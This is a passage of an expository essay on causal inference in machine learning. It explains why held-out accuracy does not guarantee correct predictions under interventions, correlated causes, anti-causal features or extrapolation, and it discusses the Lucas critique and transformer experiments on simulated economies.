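How much the copies differ also helps to diagnose a failure. Dermatologists often draw ink marks around lesions they find suspicious, and one skin-cancer model learned to rely on the ink. Because the ink helps to predict the diagnosis in the training data, every well-trained copy should use it, and removing it would reduce accuracy on similar data. But when copies disagree, some of them already don't rely on the unreliable feature. In a preliminary test, a kidney model trained without the time of day predicted held-out cases as well as one trained with it.

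### What a held-out test measures

Because held-out cases come from the same process as the training cases, 0.8x has the same held-out error under all three models of walking and mood. The errors separate only if someone assigns walking at random, here with the same variance as before:

| True model | Average mood after do(X = 2) | Held-out squared error | Squared error with random X |
|---|---|---|---|
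| Walking improves mood | 1.6 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Mood makes people walk | 0 | 0.36 | 1.64 |
| Health affects both | 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.54 |

The test fails to detect the other problems for the same reason. If every dose in the hospital equals the patient's severity, this is true of both the training patients and the test patients. A line fitted to the curve between 0 and 1 is tested only on points between 0 and 1.

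Choosing the copy that performs best on test data doesn't help much either. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 genetic scores for eye pressure from British data, each using different members of groups of closely correlated genetic variants. The rank correlation between a score's performance on British test data and its performance on people of other backgrounds was only 0.135. Across copies of BERT, the correlation between accuracy at resolving pronouns and reliance on gender was 0.08.

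The limitation comes from the source of the test cases. If the records came from an experiment that assigned X at random, the held-out error would measure how well the predictor does when someone assigns X that way.

### What narrows the choice

McCormick uses the term "identifying structure" for whatever makes it possible to answer a question about mechanisms from data. It combines restrictions on the mechanism, restrictions on how the mechanism produces the measurements, and a way of collecting data that would give different results under rival mechanisms.

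McCormick illustrates this with Mendel's peas. Crossing hybrid plants with each other gives round yellow, round green, wrinkled yellow and wrinkled green peas in the ratio 9:3:3:1. Mendel's theory of inheritance predicts this ratio, but so does a rule that makes each pea round with probability 3/4 and, independently, yellow with probability 3/4, whatever its parents. Crossing a hybrid with a wrinkled green plant distinguishes the two, because Mendel's theory then predicts equal numbers of all four types, while the other rule still predicts 9:3:3:1.

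McCormick trained 60 neural networks on the hybrid crosses alone, and 60 on data that also included other crosses, with labels. Among the networks with nearly the best test scores, the average disagreement about the decisive cross was 0.095 without the extra data and 0.029 with it. This is a mild test because the extra data included examples of that cross, so the result is clearer evidence for the value of the right experiment than for the value of labels.

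An experiment would settle the walking question quickly. With walking fixed, mood has a standard deviation of at most 1 in all three models, so the average mood of 100 people assigned to X = 2 would have a standard error of at most 0.1. That is small enough to distinguish between the models' predicted averages of 1.6, 1.0 and 0, which a survey of any size could not do.

A second environment can sometimes replace the experiment. Suppose that in another town an erratic bus service adds 1 to the variance of walking and changes nothing else. The slope of mood on walking stays at 0.8 if walking improves mood, falls to 0.4 if mood makes people walk, and falls to 0.65 if health affects both. Dividing the difference between the towns in the covariance of walking and mood by the difference in the variance of walking gives 0.8, 0 and 0.5, the true effect in each case. The calculation fails if waiting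 for buses also worsens people's mood. Large datasets often include such contrasts by accident, and McCormick accepts that more data can help in this way if they cover new conditions. Some training methods are designed to find relations that stay the same across such environments.

The shape of the noise can also show which variable is the cause. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) proves that a linear relation with independent noise can be reversed, with the noise still independent, only if the cause and the noise are both Gaussian. Suppose instead that walking improves mood, and that walking and the noise in mood are each spread evenly over a fixed range. The best moods then occur only when walking and noise are both near their maximum, so a person in such a mood must have walked close to the maximum amount, while a middling mood is consistent with a much wider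 range of walking. A line that predicts walking from mood will therefore have errors whose spread depends on mood, whereas the errors of the true line, which predicts mood from walking, have the same spread at every level of walking.

*Discovery of non-gaussian linear causal models using ICA* (2012) extends the idea to whole networks of variables, provided that every common cause is observed. If one is unobserved, the data still determine the causal order of the variables but generally not the size of the effects, according to *Causal Discovery of Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models with Unobserved Confounding* (Schkoda, Robeva and Drton, 2024).

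Time order rules out some models. If the survey measured walking in the morning and mood in the evening, the evening's mood can't have caused the walk. Health could still have affected both, so the effect of walking remains unknown.

Prior knowledge about parts of the mechanism can narrow the possibilities that the training sample leaves open. In a linear model like the one above, with a single hidden cause, a doctor who is confident that this cause's correlation with walking is no more than 0.6 can conclude that the effect of each unit of walking lies between 0.35 and 1.25. This range is wide, but it rules out harm. In the epidemic example, studies of how long patients stay infectious would determine D, and researchers could then calculate β from the early growth rate.

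Identifying the slopes of supply and demand in Marschak's market also takes only a little outside knowledge. When the tax varied for unrelated reasons, each extra unit of tax raised the price by 1/3 and cut sales by 2/3. If buyers care only about the price they pay, the tax moves them along their demand line, whose slope must be (−2/3)/(1/3) = −2. Each extra unit of tax also leaves sellers with 2/3 less per item sold, so if they care only about what they keep, the slope of supply must be (−2/3)/(−2/3) = 1. The assumptions about what buyers and sellers care about had to come from outside the price records.

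## How predictions go wrong when inputs are set or conditions change

Without such outside assumptions, a predictor can be accurate as long as its inputs arise as they did in the training sample. After that, it can fail in different ways, depending on whether causes that used to vary together stop doing so, someone directly changes an input that was only a symptom of the outcome, or an input moves outside the range of the training data.

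### Causes that moved together

Hot air outdoors tends to be dry, so an engineer who tests a plastic part outdoors will rarely see it hot and damp at once. Kraus (2026), in *Physics-constrained differentiable causal discovery of constitutive mechanisms through boundary value problems*, simulated what such an engineer would learn. The specimen was a plate with a hole, whose stiffness, swelling and damage depended on temperature and moisture. In four tests, the climate followed the outdoor pattern, with a correlation of −0.998 between temperature and moisture. In another four, a climate chamber varied the two separately.

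Kraus fitted models to each set of tests and used them to predict the force on the plate in two new climates. The outdoor models were off by an average of 3.6% in a hot, dry climate like those of the outdoor tests, but by 16.9% in a hot, humid one, where the worst of five runs was off by 41.5%. Checking them only in a familiar climate would not have revealed these larger errors. The models from the climate chamber stayed within 3.2% in both climates.

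The swelling shows how this happens. Heating the material by 20 degrees expands it by 1.4 parts per thousand, and an extra unit of moisture expands it by 2.0. Outdoors, moisture fell by about 0.8 units when the temperature rose by 20 degrees, so the net change was 1.4 − 1.6 = −0.2. The outdoor models got the net change nearly right, at −0.19. But their estimates of the separate effects of temperature and moisture varied from run to run, with standard deviations of 0.29 and 0.35, compared with about 0.01 for the climate chamber.

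Suppose a model overestimates the temperature effect by 0.28 and the moisture effect by 0.35. Outdoors the two errors cancel, because 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28. In a climate 16 degrees hotter and 0.8 units damper than average, they add up, and the model overstates the swelling by about 19%. A model that underestimated both effects by the same amounts would fit the outdoor data equally well but understate the swelling there by about 19%.

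The records include both temperature and moisture, so there is no hidden confounder. They lack overlap, so a few tests in hot, humid conditions would help, but recording another variable wouldn't. The outdoor tests did contain some information, because the climate strayed slightly from the usual line. With perfect measurements, this variation was enough to recover every effect correctly, but measurement noise of about a hundredth of a pixel was enough to hide it.

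ACE2-SHiELD, a much larger model, has failed in the same way. It is a neural network that imitates a physics-based climate simulator, and it was trained on simulations of 1940 to 2020, when sea temperature and carbon dioxide rose together. It reproduced held-out years accurately, but when researchers warmed the seas by 4 degrees and left carbon dioxide unchanged, it predicted that the land would cool. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) also reports that when carbon dioxide was held at its 1979 level while the seas warmed as they really did, the network's air temperature rose by only about 0.3 degrees between 1980 and 2020. The rise was small because training had linked much of the warming that came from the sea to carbon dioxide instead.

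Clark and colleagues ran new simulations in which the seas warmed steadily and carbon dioxide jumped to a random level every 30 days. A network trained on a mix of old and new data matched the simulator's response to the 4-degree warming with a typical error of 0.22 degrees, although its training data covered fewer years than its predecessor's. The new network also had a better architecture, but versions of it trained without the random carbon dioxide did worse.

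The choice of algorithm also affects how a model divides an effect between correlated inputs. Pichler and Hartig (2023), in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, simulated two inputs with a correlation of 0.9, only one of which affected the outcome. Random forests attributed part of the effect to the other input. A plain neural network attributed the effect almost correctly, but one trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, did not. Even the plain network needed far more training to separate the inputs than to predict well, so someone who stops training once the validation error levels off may stop too early to separate them.

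An analyst can check the training inputs for this problem before using the model. For two inputs with correlation ρ, the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − ρ²), measures how much their correlation inflates the variance of each estimated effect. It is about 2 at a correlation of 0.7 and was over 200 in the outdoor tests. When Kraus weakened the correlation in steps to about −0.7, the number of effects that the models attributed to the wrong variable fell from 1.2 per run to zero. Other errors, caused by measurement noise, remained.

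### Inputs that are effects of the outcome

An open umbrella is an effect of the rain it helps to predict. A predictor that relies on such an anti-causal feature may do very well until something disturbs the feature. Let X₁ be a cause of the outcome Y, and X₂ an effect of it:

- Y = X₁ + e
- X₂ = Y + n

X₁, e and n are independent and Gaussian with mean 0. X₁ and e have variance 1, and n has variance 0.25.

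Given X₁, Y has variance 1, and X₂ measures Y with error variance 0.25. The best estimate of Y weights X₁ and X₂ by the inverse of these variances, 1 to 4, which gives 0.2X₁ + 0.8X₂. Its error is 0.2e − 0.8n, with variance 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2. The best predictor from X₁ alone is X₁ itself, with error variance 1. Given both inputs, ERM will therefore rely mainly on X₂, the effect.

If the readings get noisier and the variance of n rises to s, the fitted predictor's error becomes 0.04 + 0.64s, which stays below 1 until s reaches 1.5, six times its training value. So the predictor that uses the effect can remain more accurate than the purely causal one even when the effect is much noisier than it was in training.

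It does worse if someone sets X₂ to a value c. X₂ then carries no information about Y, but the predictor still gives it a weight of 0.8, and the expected squared error is 1.64 + 0.64c². This exceeds 1 whatever c is. Other changes have quite different results:

| What changes | Error using X₁ alone | Error using X₁ and X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.2 |
| Someone sets X₁ | 1 | 0.2 |
| The variance of n rises to 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
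| The variance of n rises to 4 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Someone sets X₂ to 0 | 1 | 1.64 |
| Someone sets X₂ to 2 | 1 | 4.2 |
| X₁ stops affecting Y | 2 | 0.24 |

In the last row, the mechanism that generates Y changes. The causal predictor then does far worse than the predictor that uses X₂, because X₂ still reflects the changes in Y.

In the row where someone sets X₁, the error stays at 0.2 only if X₂ is measured afterwards. Suppose a planner wants to know in advance what a one-unit rise in X₁ would do. If the planner changes X₁ in the fitted formula but leaves X₂ at its old value, the formula gives an effect of 0.2, when the true effect is 1.

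Adding some interventions to the training data doesn't fully solve the problem. If someone had set X₂ at random in half the records, with its usual variance, the best linear predictor for the pooled data would be 0.875X₁ + 0.25X₂. This predictor relies much less on X₂, but it is still wrong whenever someone sets X₂. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025) likewise shows, for a similar linear model, that the predictor that minimises the average error on such a mixture is not robust to the intervention. A model that could identify the interventional records would do better, because it could give X₂ zero weight in those records alone.

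Predictions from anti-causal features can also go wrong when nobody has intervened on them. Take a test that is positive for 90% of people with a disease and 10% of those without it. If half the training cases have the disease, a positive result means a 90% chance of disease. In a population where only 10% have it, the same result means a 50% chance, although the test works as before. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) makes this point about classifiers that infer a writer's opinion from the text. Even if people with a given opinion write the same way everywhere, the best prediction from their words depends on how common the opinion is. In the disease example, the change is fairly easy to notice because the share of positive tests would drop from 50% to 18%, and anyone who knows the new rate of disease can correct the predictions with Bayes' rule.

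Pichler and Hartig simulated a medical example in which models trained on an observational study were used to predict lung cancer in a second observational study and in a randomised trial. One set of models used smoking, diet and lung volume, and another used only smoking and diet. Lung volume was a collider, or common effect, and including it biased the estimated effect of smoking. The models with lung volume still predicted slightly better in the second observational study, but the models without it did better in the trial, where participants received treatment for their lung volume and financial support, which broke the old correlations.

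The result held for random forests, boosted trees and neural networks. But among the models that used lung volume, the random forest had the lowest error in the trial, even though it was the worst of the three at separating the effects of smoking and diet. Pichler and Hartig think its mistakes happened to offset each other. A single good result under an intervention is therefore weak evidence that a model estimates the effects correctly.

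The simplest check for an anti-causal feature is to find out when it was recorded. If X₂ was recorded after the outcome began, it may be an effect of the outcome. Another check is to change one part of the input and see whether the prediction changes. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that predicts a film's star rating from a review. Replacing Adam Sandler's name with Hugh Grant's shouldn't change the prediction. In the numerical example, raising X₂ by one unit raises the prediction by 0.8 but doesn't change Y.

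Such a test shows what the predictor relies on, but the tester must already know which parts of the input shouldn't matter. A predictor that fails the test isn't necessarily worse in use, as the wide range from s = 0.25 to s = 1.5 illustrates. Veitch and colleagues also find that a predictor built to pass such a test may discard information that is useful in every setting.

Scores that rank a model's inputs by importance are a poor substitute for causal knowledge. They would rank X₂ well above X₁, even though X₁ is the only cause. They can also overlook variables that matter. *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning* (Vowels, 2022) simulated a system of nine variables and found that common importance scores for random forests and neural networks rated some inputs as unimportant even though they were strongly correlated with the outcome.

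### Values outside the training range

Even a predictor that uses all the causes of an outcome and nothing else must extrapolate when an input lies outside the training range. Its predictions there depend on the form of the function it fits. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained three small neural networks on y = x² for x between −3 and 3. The networks differed only in their activation function, the simple curve that each unit applies to its input, and all three fitted the training range almost perfectly.

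A network with ReLU units, which are straight lines with one bend, continues roughly along its last slope. If that slope is 6, it predicts 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. The network with sigmoid units, which flatten out at both ends, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The network with GELU units, a smoothed version of ReLU, stayed closest to the curve up to x = 6, but further out it also grew only in a straight line. In a separate run, a GELU network predicted about 1,100 at x = 200, where the true value is 40,000.

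*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the predictions of a two-layer ReLU network quickly become linear along any direction out of the training range. This causes errors where the true function is curved, but helps where it is straight. For example, a ReLU network trained on y = |x| can extrapolate correctly at any distance, provided that the training range includes the bend. Rocha and colleagues conclude that a model generalises beyond its data only if its form matches the real mechanism. This is right for exact predictions at any distance, but too strict for ordinary use, where approximate predictions slightly outside the training range may be enough.

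Large networks don't always continue a trend when inputs are unfamiliar. Rocha and colleagues cite experiments in which the predictions of networks with many inputs moved towards a constant as the inputs became less familiar. This constant was close to the best single guess for the training data. Wrong predictions of this kind are harder to spot than absurd ones because they are plausible.

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, measured the effect on engineering data. In one case, models learned the heating needs of buildings with glazing ratios of up to 25%, then predicted them at 40%. The correct average was 25.4 kWh per square metre. Two tree-based models predicted 22.8, the value they had learned at 25%, because a tree returns the same answer for every input beyond its last split.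 A group of neural networks extended the trend and predicted 24.5. A Gaussian process, which falls back towards an average when it has no nearby data, predicted 21.9.

How much the error grew depended on the dataset. For a power plant on days hotter than any in training, the typical model's error was 1.4 times as large as on familiar days. For yacht drag at speeds higher than any in training, the error was 70 times as large as at familiar speeds, because drag rises steeply at those higher speeds.

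The models' uncertainty estimates were little help. Lawal and colleagues compared 12 methods that attach a range to each prediction, meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. Across seven datasets with hard shifts, the ranges from the 11 methods that always give one contained the true value between 40% and 75% of the time on average. The remaining method can withhold a range when its calibration data are too unlike the new case, and it did so 98% of the time on the five datasets with values outside the training range. An engineer could treat a withheld range as a warning, or simply check whether each new input falls within the range of the training data.

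Range checks do not detect a change in the mechanism itself. In another of the datasets, a cheap air-quality sensor was calibrated against a reference instrument before December and then used through the winter. Errors doubled, although no more than 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the earlier range of any one input. The relation between the sensor's response and the true carbon monoxide level had changed, which only new reference measurements could have shown.

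Weather forecasting suggests that not every extreme case lies outside what a model has learned. According to *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), earlier evaluations found substantial shortcomings in AI forecasts of record-breaking weather and severe tropical cyclones. In its own tests on 178 cyclones, the AI models in operational use showed a larger improvement over the standard physics-based forecasts near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, found that AI models that forecast a range of outcomes beat the leading European physics-based system on record heat in every region and at every lead time studied. They attribute many of the earlier bad results to unfair comparisons between single-valued forecasts. The AI models may also do well because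 they are trained on data from the whole planet, where the combination of pressure, wind and soil moisture behind one town's record is often ordinary.

### In what sense the errors are unpredictable

Anyone who knows the mechanisms and the intervention can calculate these errors in advance, as in the table for X₁ and X₂. The errors cannot be predicted from the training data alone, because those data are compatible with several mechanisms that imply different errors.

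Models fitted to outdoor data can differ in the direction of their error as well as its size. In Kraus's hot, humid climate, the true average damage to the plate was 0.084. One outdoor model predicted 0.036 and another 0.150, although the two runs differed only in measurement noise and the starting values for the fit. Averaging more such models wouldn't necessarily bring the answer closer to the truth, because nothing in the outdoor data makes their errors average out to zero.

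The error also depends on which intervention takes place. The same formula, 0.2X₁ + 0.8X₂, has an error of 0.2 when someone sets X₁ and 4.2 when someone sets X₂ to 2. You can't tell from results on held-out data which kind of change will do harm. Lawal and colleagues tuned each method on data from the training range and checked whether the improvement carried over. It carried over somewhat to new cases of the same kind (rank correlation 0.33) but hardly at all to the hard shifts (0.04). One change of settings made a method's score 60% better on the buildings and 419% worse on a set of ship engines.

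Knowing part of the mechanism can make the errors partly predictable. In the market for a taxed good, an economist who knows only that keen buyers push the price up can tell that the fitted slope of −1/2 is higher than the true slope of demand, but not by how much. A high variance inflation factor identifies questions that can't be answered from the data, but it doesn't show the direction of the errors.

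### When predictions hold

*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) gives conditions under which a predictor built on causes still works when the environment changes. If the mechanism that produces the outcome stays the same and there is no unmeasured confounding, the average outcome is the same in every environment, whether the causes are observed at given values or set to them. The first condition fails if, for example, people respond differently once they learn of the intervention. The second can easily fail when a cause is missing from the data, as severity was missing from the hospital's records.

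A fitted model also needs data near the values where it will be used, or a functional form that happens to be right outside the range of the data. When all these conditions hold, ordinary training is enough, as it was after the hospital recorded severity.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The outdoor models got the separate effects wrong but still predicted well in the hot, dry climate, because their errors cancelled there. The predictor that used X₂ did not get worse when someone set X₁.

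The four tests behind the climate-chamber models varied temperature or moisture but never raised both together, so the hot, humid climate was outside their data too. The models still predicted it well because they assumed no interaction between heat and moisture, and the simulated material had none. Kraus notes that real materials do show such interactions, and that tests that vary one factor at a time can't detect them.

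## When people respond to the change: the Lucas critique and its test on transformers

Workers, firms and consumers act partly on what they expect, and a new policy can change their expectations. Kraus's plate, by contrast, swells the same way whether or not anyone has announced the next test. A relation fitted to people's past behavior can then fail under a new policy even if every recorded variable stays within its old range. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, and their usual example is the relation between inflation and unemployment.

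### The Phillips curve

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips published a study that found British wages between 1861 and 1957 had tended to rise faster in years of low unemployment. Economists soon drew similar curves for prices and for other countries, and by the 1960s many of them believed a government could choose less unemployment if it accepted more inflation. The large forecasting models of the period included this trade-off.

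Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps disputed the tradeoff between inflation and unemployment before it broke down. Suppose everyone expects prices to rise by 2% a year and wage contracts allow for that. If the government pushes inflation up to 5%, firms receive 5% more for their goods but pay wages based on 2%. Labor becomes cheaper relative to prices, so firms hire more and unemployment falls. In the next round of contracts, workers ask for 5%. Hiring returns to its old level, and inflation stays at 5%. To keep unemployment down, the government would have to surprise people again with a still higher rate. The blog post *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013) identifies this argument as the motive for Lucas's paper.

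In the 1970s, as Gupta and Imas recount in *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?*, oil shocks raised both inflation and unemployment. Policymakers relied on the Phillips curve and stimulated demand to bring unemployment down, but they got high inflation together with high unemployment, known as stagflation. Workers who expected prices to keep rising demanded higher wages, and firms hired fewer workers.

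The episode is weaker evidence for Friedman and Phelps than its fame suggests, because higher oil prices raise costs and cut output even if expectations don't change. Many Keynesian economists thought this explained most of the stagflation. The argument is easier to judge in a model that excludes other causes.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, published in 1976, describes an economy in which a Phillips curve fits the records well but is useless for choosing an inflation rate. Producers in many separate markets see the price of their own good but not the general price level. They want to sell more when their own price rises relative to others, but not when all prices rise together. In logarithms, so that small differences are roughly percentages:

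- Own price: pᵢ = p + zᵢ
- Best estimate of the general price level: (1 − w)pᵢ + wp̄, where w = τ²/(σ² + τ²)
- Output above normal: β × (own price − estimate) = wβ(pᵢ − p̄)

Here p is the general price level, p̄ is the level people expected, and zᵢ is whatever affects only one market. The variance of p around p̄ is σ², and the variance of zᵢ is τ². When the general price level is usually close to what people expected, w is close to 1, and producers interpret most of an unexpected rise in their own price as a rise in its relative price.

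Averaging over all the markets removes zᵢ. If prices rise by π a year on average, with an independent surprise each year, then people expect last year's price level plus π, and

output above normal = wβ × (inflation − π)

Suppose β is 1, average inflation is 2%, and the standard deviations σ and τ are 1 and 2 percentage points. Then w is 4/5, and regressing output on inflation gives a slope of 0.8. The slope would be the same in held-out years, and Lucas notes that adding past inflation to the regression would not improve the fit.

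Now the government raises average inflation to 7%. The regression predicts that output will be 4% above normal every year. This is correct for the first year if nobody expected the change. Once producers expect 7%, output returns to normal, while inflation still averages 7%. If the new policy also makes inflation less predictable, doubling σ to 2 points, then w falls to 1/2 and the slope of the curve drops from 0.8 to 0.5.

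β stays the same throughout. Producers respond to a relative price exactly as before, and only their estimate of it has changed. A new inflation policy replaces only the government's mechanism, yet the fitted output equation changes too, so it wasn't a mechanism but a combination of the producers' response and the expectations they formed under the old policy.

Economists had tried to test Friedman and Phelps's claim by running simulations on most of the major forecasting models, and the results uniformly contradicted it. Lucas showed why these results were not evidence against the claim. Suppose half of each year's inflation carries over into the next. The regression then gives coefficients of 0.8 on this year's inflation and −0.4 on last year's, and the usual method adds them to get a "long-run" trade-off of 0.4, even though the long-run trade-off in the economy that produced the data is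 still zero.

The errors can be large for other policies too. A leading study by Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how much firms invest in response to a tax credit, assuming that firms expect any credit to last. Lucas used an interest rate of 14% and wear of 15% a year. At those rates, and ignoring other taxes, a machine with a price of 100 costs a firm 29 a year to use. A permanent credit of 10% lowers this to 26.1, because the machine is cheaper to buy but also worth less afterwards.

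Suppose instead that the credit is usually off for about five years and then on for one. A firm that buys while it is on pays 90, and a year later the remaining 85% of the machine is valued at the full price, so the year's use costs 17.6. While the credit is off, the year's use costs 30.7, because each year there is a one-in-five chance that the credit will return and lower the machine's value. Switching the credit on cuts the cost by 13.1 instead of 2.9, so the effect on investment is about 4.5 times as large as the standard method would predict. Lucas thought that a more realistic delay in firms' response would reduce this ratio somewhat.

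### What Lucas wanted instead

Lucas accepted that the big models forecast well in the short term. But forecasters ignored data from before 1947, refitted their equations often, and adjusted the constant terms after a run of errors, which Lucas took as a sign that the coefficients were drifting. If a coefficient moves up or down at random by about 0.05 a quarter, the change hardly affects next quarter's forecast, but after 25 years the coefficient will typically be off by 0.5. Accurate forecasts one quarter ahead are therefore little evidence that a model can predict the effects of a policy meant to last for decades.

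The alternative was to treat a policy as a rule and to model how people respond to the rule:

- Policy: xₜ = G(yₜ, λ, ηₜ)
- The rest of the economy: yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ(λ), εₜ)

Here x is the policy variable, y is the state of the economy, and η and ε are noise. The parameters λ describe the policy rule, and θ describes people's behavior. Econometricians ordinarily estimated one fixed θ. Lucas wanted the function θ(λ), which gives how people would behave under each rule. In the Phillips example, λ includes π and σ, and θ includes the slope and the constant of the fitted curve.

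To derive θ(λ), an economist needs to know what people want and what they expect under each rule. This is the search for more autonomous relations that Haavelmo and Marschak had described, applied to individual decisions. Lucas stressed that economists can predict responses only to rules that people understand. If a government changes course through a series of unannounced decisions, people will learn the new pattern only gradually, and nobody can say in advance how they will respond in the meantime.

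### Are structural models any better?

A model of preferences and expectations needs many assumptions, and if they are wrong, the model may predict no better than the curve it replaces. In 1980 the economist Christopher Sims called the assumptions that identified large economic models "incredible". In the market for a taxed good, the tax revealed the demand slope because it affected buyers only through the price. The weather in Brazil does not reveal the demand slope for coffee in the same way, because buyers who hear of bad weather will stock up before the price rises, so the weather shifts demand as well as supply.

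Sims proposed vector autoregressions (VARs), which regress each variable on recent past values of all the variables and need no such restrictions. But a VAR is a reduced form, so the Lucas critique applies to it. Sims was also less critical of the large models than Lucas was, and thought they were useful for forecasting and policy despite their assumptions.

Most macroeconomists followed Lucas, and from the 1980s they built dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, in which households and firms plan ahead and random shocks hit the economy. *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective* (McDonald and Shalizi, 2022) cites a 2010 study by Edge and Gürkaynak that found that DSGE models forecast poorly. McDonald and Shalizi argue that a model with the right causal structure should also predict well, so poor forecasts count against the structure.

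Edge and Gürkaynak instead attributed the poor forecasts to central banks keeping the economy under close control. In a house with a good thermostat, even a perfect model of the heating couldn't forecast the small changes in temperature that remain. A correct model can therefore forecast poorly in a stable period. But poor forecasts give no reason to think that a particular DSGE model is correct, and economists can't cite forecasting success as a reason to trust it for policy advice.

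McDonald and Shalizi devised a more direct test. They gave a standard DSGE model mislabelled data, such as hours worked in place of investment, and reported that it often forecast better than with the right labels. A model that captured the structure of the economy should do much worse with the wrong labels. However, Shalizi (2022) later acknowledged in *Your Favorite DSGE Sucks* that bugs in the code affect all of their numerical results, but still expected the general pattern to hold because an older model had behaved similarly with other software.

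Lucas's remedy also raises a puzzle when a government changes its policy rule. The economist assumes that people expect the old rule to last forever and then, after the change, expect the same of the new one. But people with rational expectations would have allowed for a change all along. According to Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showed that the strategy of Lucas and Thomas Sargent is itself open to the Lucas critique. Grossman proposed modelling the government's choices as well. This would improve forecasts but leave less room to ask what a government should do, since the model already determines what it will do.

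The critique matters more in some cases than in others. One of Lucas's examples is a permanent rise in income. Suppose consumers normally estimate their long-run income from a weighted average of past incomes, in which each year counts 0.6 times as much as the year after it, and discount the future by 5% a year. If they know that the rise is permanent, they adjust their spending at once. An equation fitted to their earlier behavior predicts only 43% of that adjustment in the first year, but 93% by the fifth. For a policy like this, a forecaster who cares about the long run could still use the equation safely.

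An economist may also be able to predict the effect of a new policy rule without choosing a full model. In a broad class of models, a central bank's rule affects people only through the interest rates they expect, so measured responses to past surprises in those rates are enough to predict a different rule's effect. Existing studies mostly measure surprises about rates in the near future, so economists still need a model to extrapolate to longer-lasting changes, and the answer depends on how people form expectations.

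### Training a transformer on a simulated economy

If a neural network could learn θ(λ) from data, nobody would have to derive it from assumptions about preferences. In December 2025, Gupta and Imas tested this idea with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. They used a New Keynesian model, a small DSGE model in which spending and inflation depend on what people expect and the central bank sets the interest rate. They simulated it with many different parameters and trained the transformer to predict the interest rate, inflation and the output gap (how far output is from its normal level).

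The transformer's forecasts over 50 periods nearly matched the true values when the parameters had not occurred in training. It got the turning points right and only slightly underpredicted the most extreme movements. Gupta and Imas then looked at its response to a single shock to the central bank's policy, to firms' costs or to the natural interest rate. The predicted responses generally began with the right sign and were roughly the right size in the long run. In between, they swung up and down and sometimes changed sign, which the true responses did not.

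For comparison, Gupta and Imas fitted a linear reduced form that predicts each variable from past values, much like the models Lucas had criticised. Its mean squared error was about ten times the transformer's, and it greatly overestimated the initial effect of shocks. They concluded that transformers weaken the critique in practice but don't eliminate it, and that economists should get used to structure that is "learned, rather than assumed".

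The comparison was unequal, though. In a later note, Gupta and Imas acknowledged that the transformer had received the DSGE model's parameters and the shocks as inputs, which no real forecaster has. These inputs determine the DSGE model's outcomes, so the transformer had to learn to solve a given model, which is easier than identifying the model that produced the data. Gupta and Imas also noted that a VAR already fits this kind of linear economy quite well. Much of the tenfold difference in error therefore probably came from the extra inputs.

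In a second experiment, the transformer saw only the observed variables and was compared with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating hidden quantities from a series of observations. The transformer again had a substantially lower error. According to the Substack post *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, the data came from a vector autoregression (VAR) with changing coefficients, and the transformer had trained on many series while the filter had only one to learn from. This experiment was a fairer test of forecasting than the first, but it did not repeat the test of policy changes.

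The post also points out that the test parameters in the first experiment came from the same distribution as the training parameters, so the model was tested on new values but not on a new kind of economy. Apoorva Lal repeated the exercise with parameters further from the training data, and both the forecasts and the responses to shocks got worse.

So the transformer could approximate θ(λ) when it had seen many values of λ and was told which one applied, even though no one gave it the equations. But history contains few changes of policy rule, and they aren't labelled. For this reason, another reply, *Economists are becoming scaling-pilled*, calls the experiment a "proof of capacity" and notes that modern history has only one Great Recession and one COVID shock.

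The reply proposes using models that reason in language. No one could have predicted the inflation that followed the pandemic from past inflation rates alone, but a model that read the news in February 2020 might have reasoned that lockdowns would cause shortages, and that shortages and government stimulus would raise prices. This is plausible, since people form their expectations partly from the news, but the reply includes no test of it. Whether language models have reliable models of the world is a separate question.

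### Simulated data for real forecasts

Chib, Tan and Zhang (2026) trained transformers to forecast the actual US economy in *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*. (The Substack post above has the same title because it also discusses an early version of their paper.) Only a few hundred quarters of data exist, far too few to train such a network, so they simulated more with a DSGE model. They estimated the model on data from 1947 to 1959, drew 10,000 plausible sets of parameters, and simulated 1,000 quarters with each, for a total of 10 million. The training batches contained 90% simulated data and 10% real data from 1960 to 2017.

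The task was to predict which tenth of its usual range each of seven variables would fall into in the next quarter. The test covered the 31 quarters from late 2017 to mid-2025. By guessing at random, a forecaster would be right about three times for each variable. The number of correct predictions was:

| Variable | VAR | Transformer, 90% simulated data | Transformer, 10% simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
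| Output growth | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Consumption growth | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Investment growth | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Wage growth | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Hours worked | 25 | 25 | 24 |
| Inflation | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Interest rate | 15 | 22 | 18 |

With mostly simulated data, the transformer was never less accurate than the VAR, but seven of its ten extra correct predictions were for the interest rate, where its accuracy was 71% and the VAR's was 48%. It also assigned higher probabilities to the actual outcomes for five of the seven variables. With mostly real data, it overfitted and did worse overall. The theory in the DSGE model therefore seems to have helped, even though such models have a poor record when economists forecast with them directly. For hours worked, however, the transformer's probabilities were better with less simulated data, perhaps because the DSGE model describes that variable badly.

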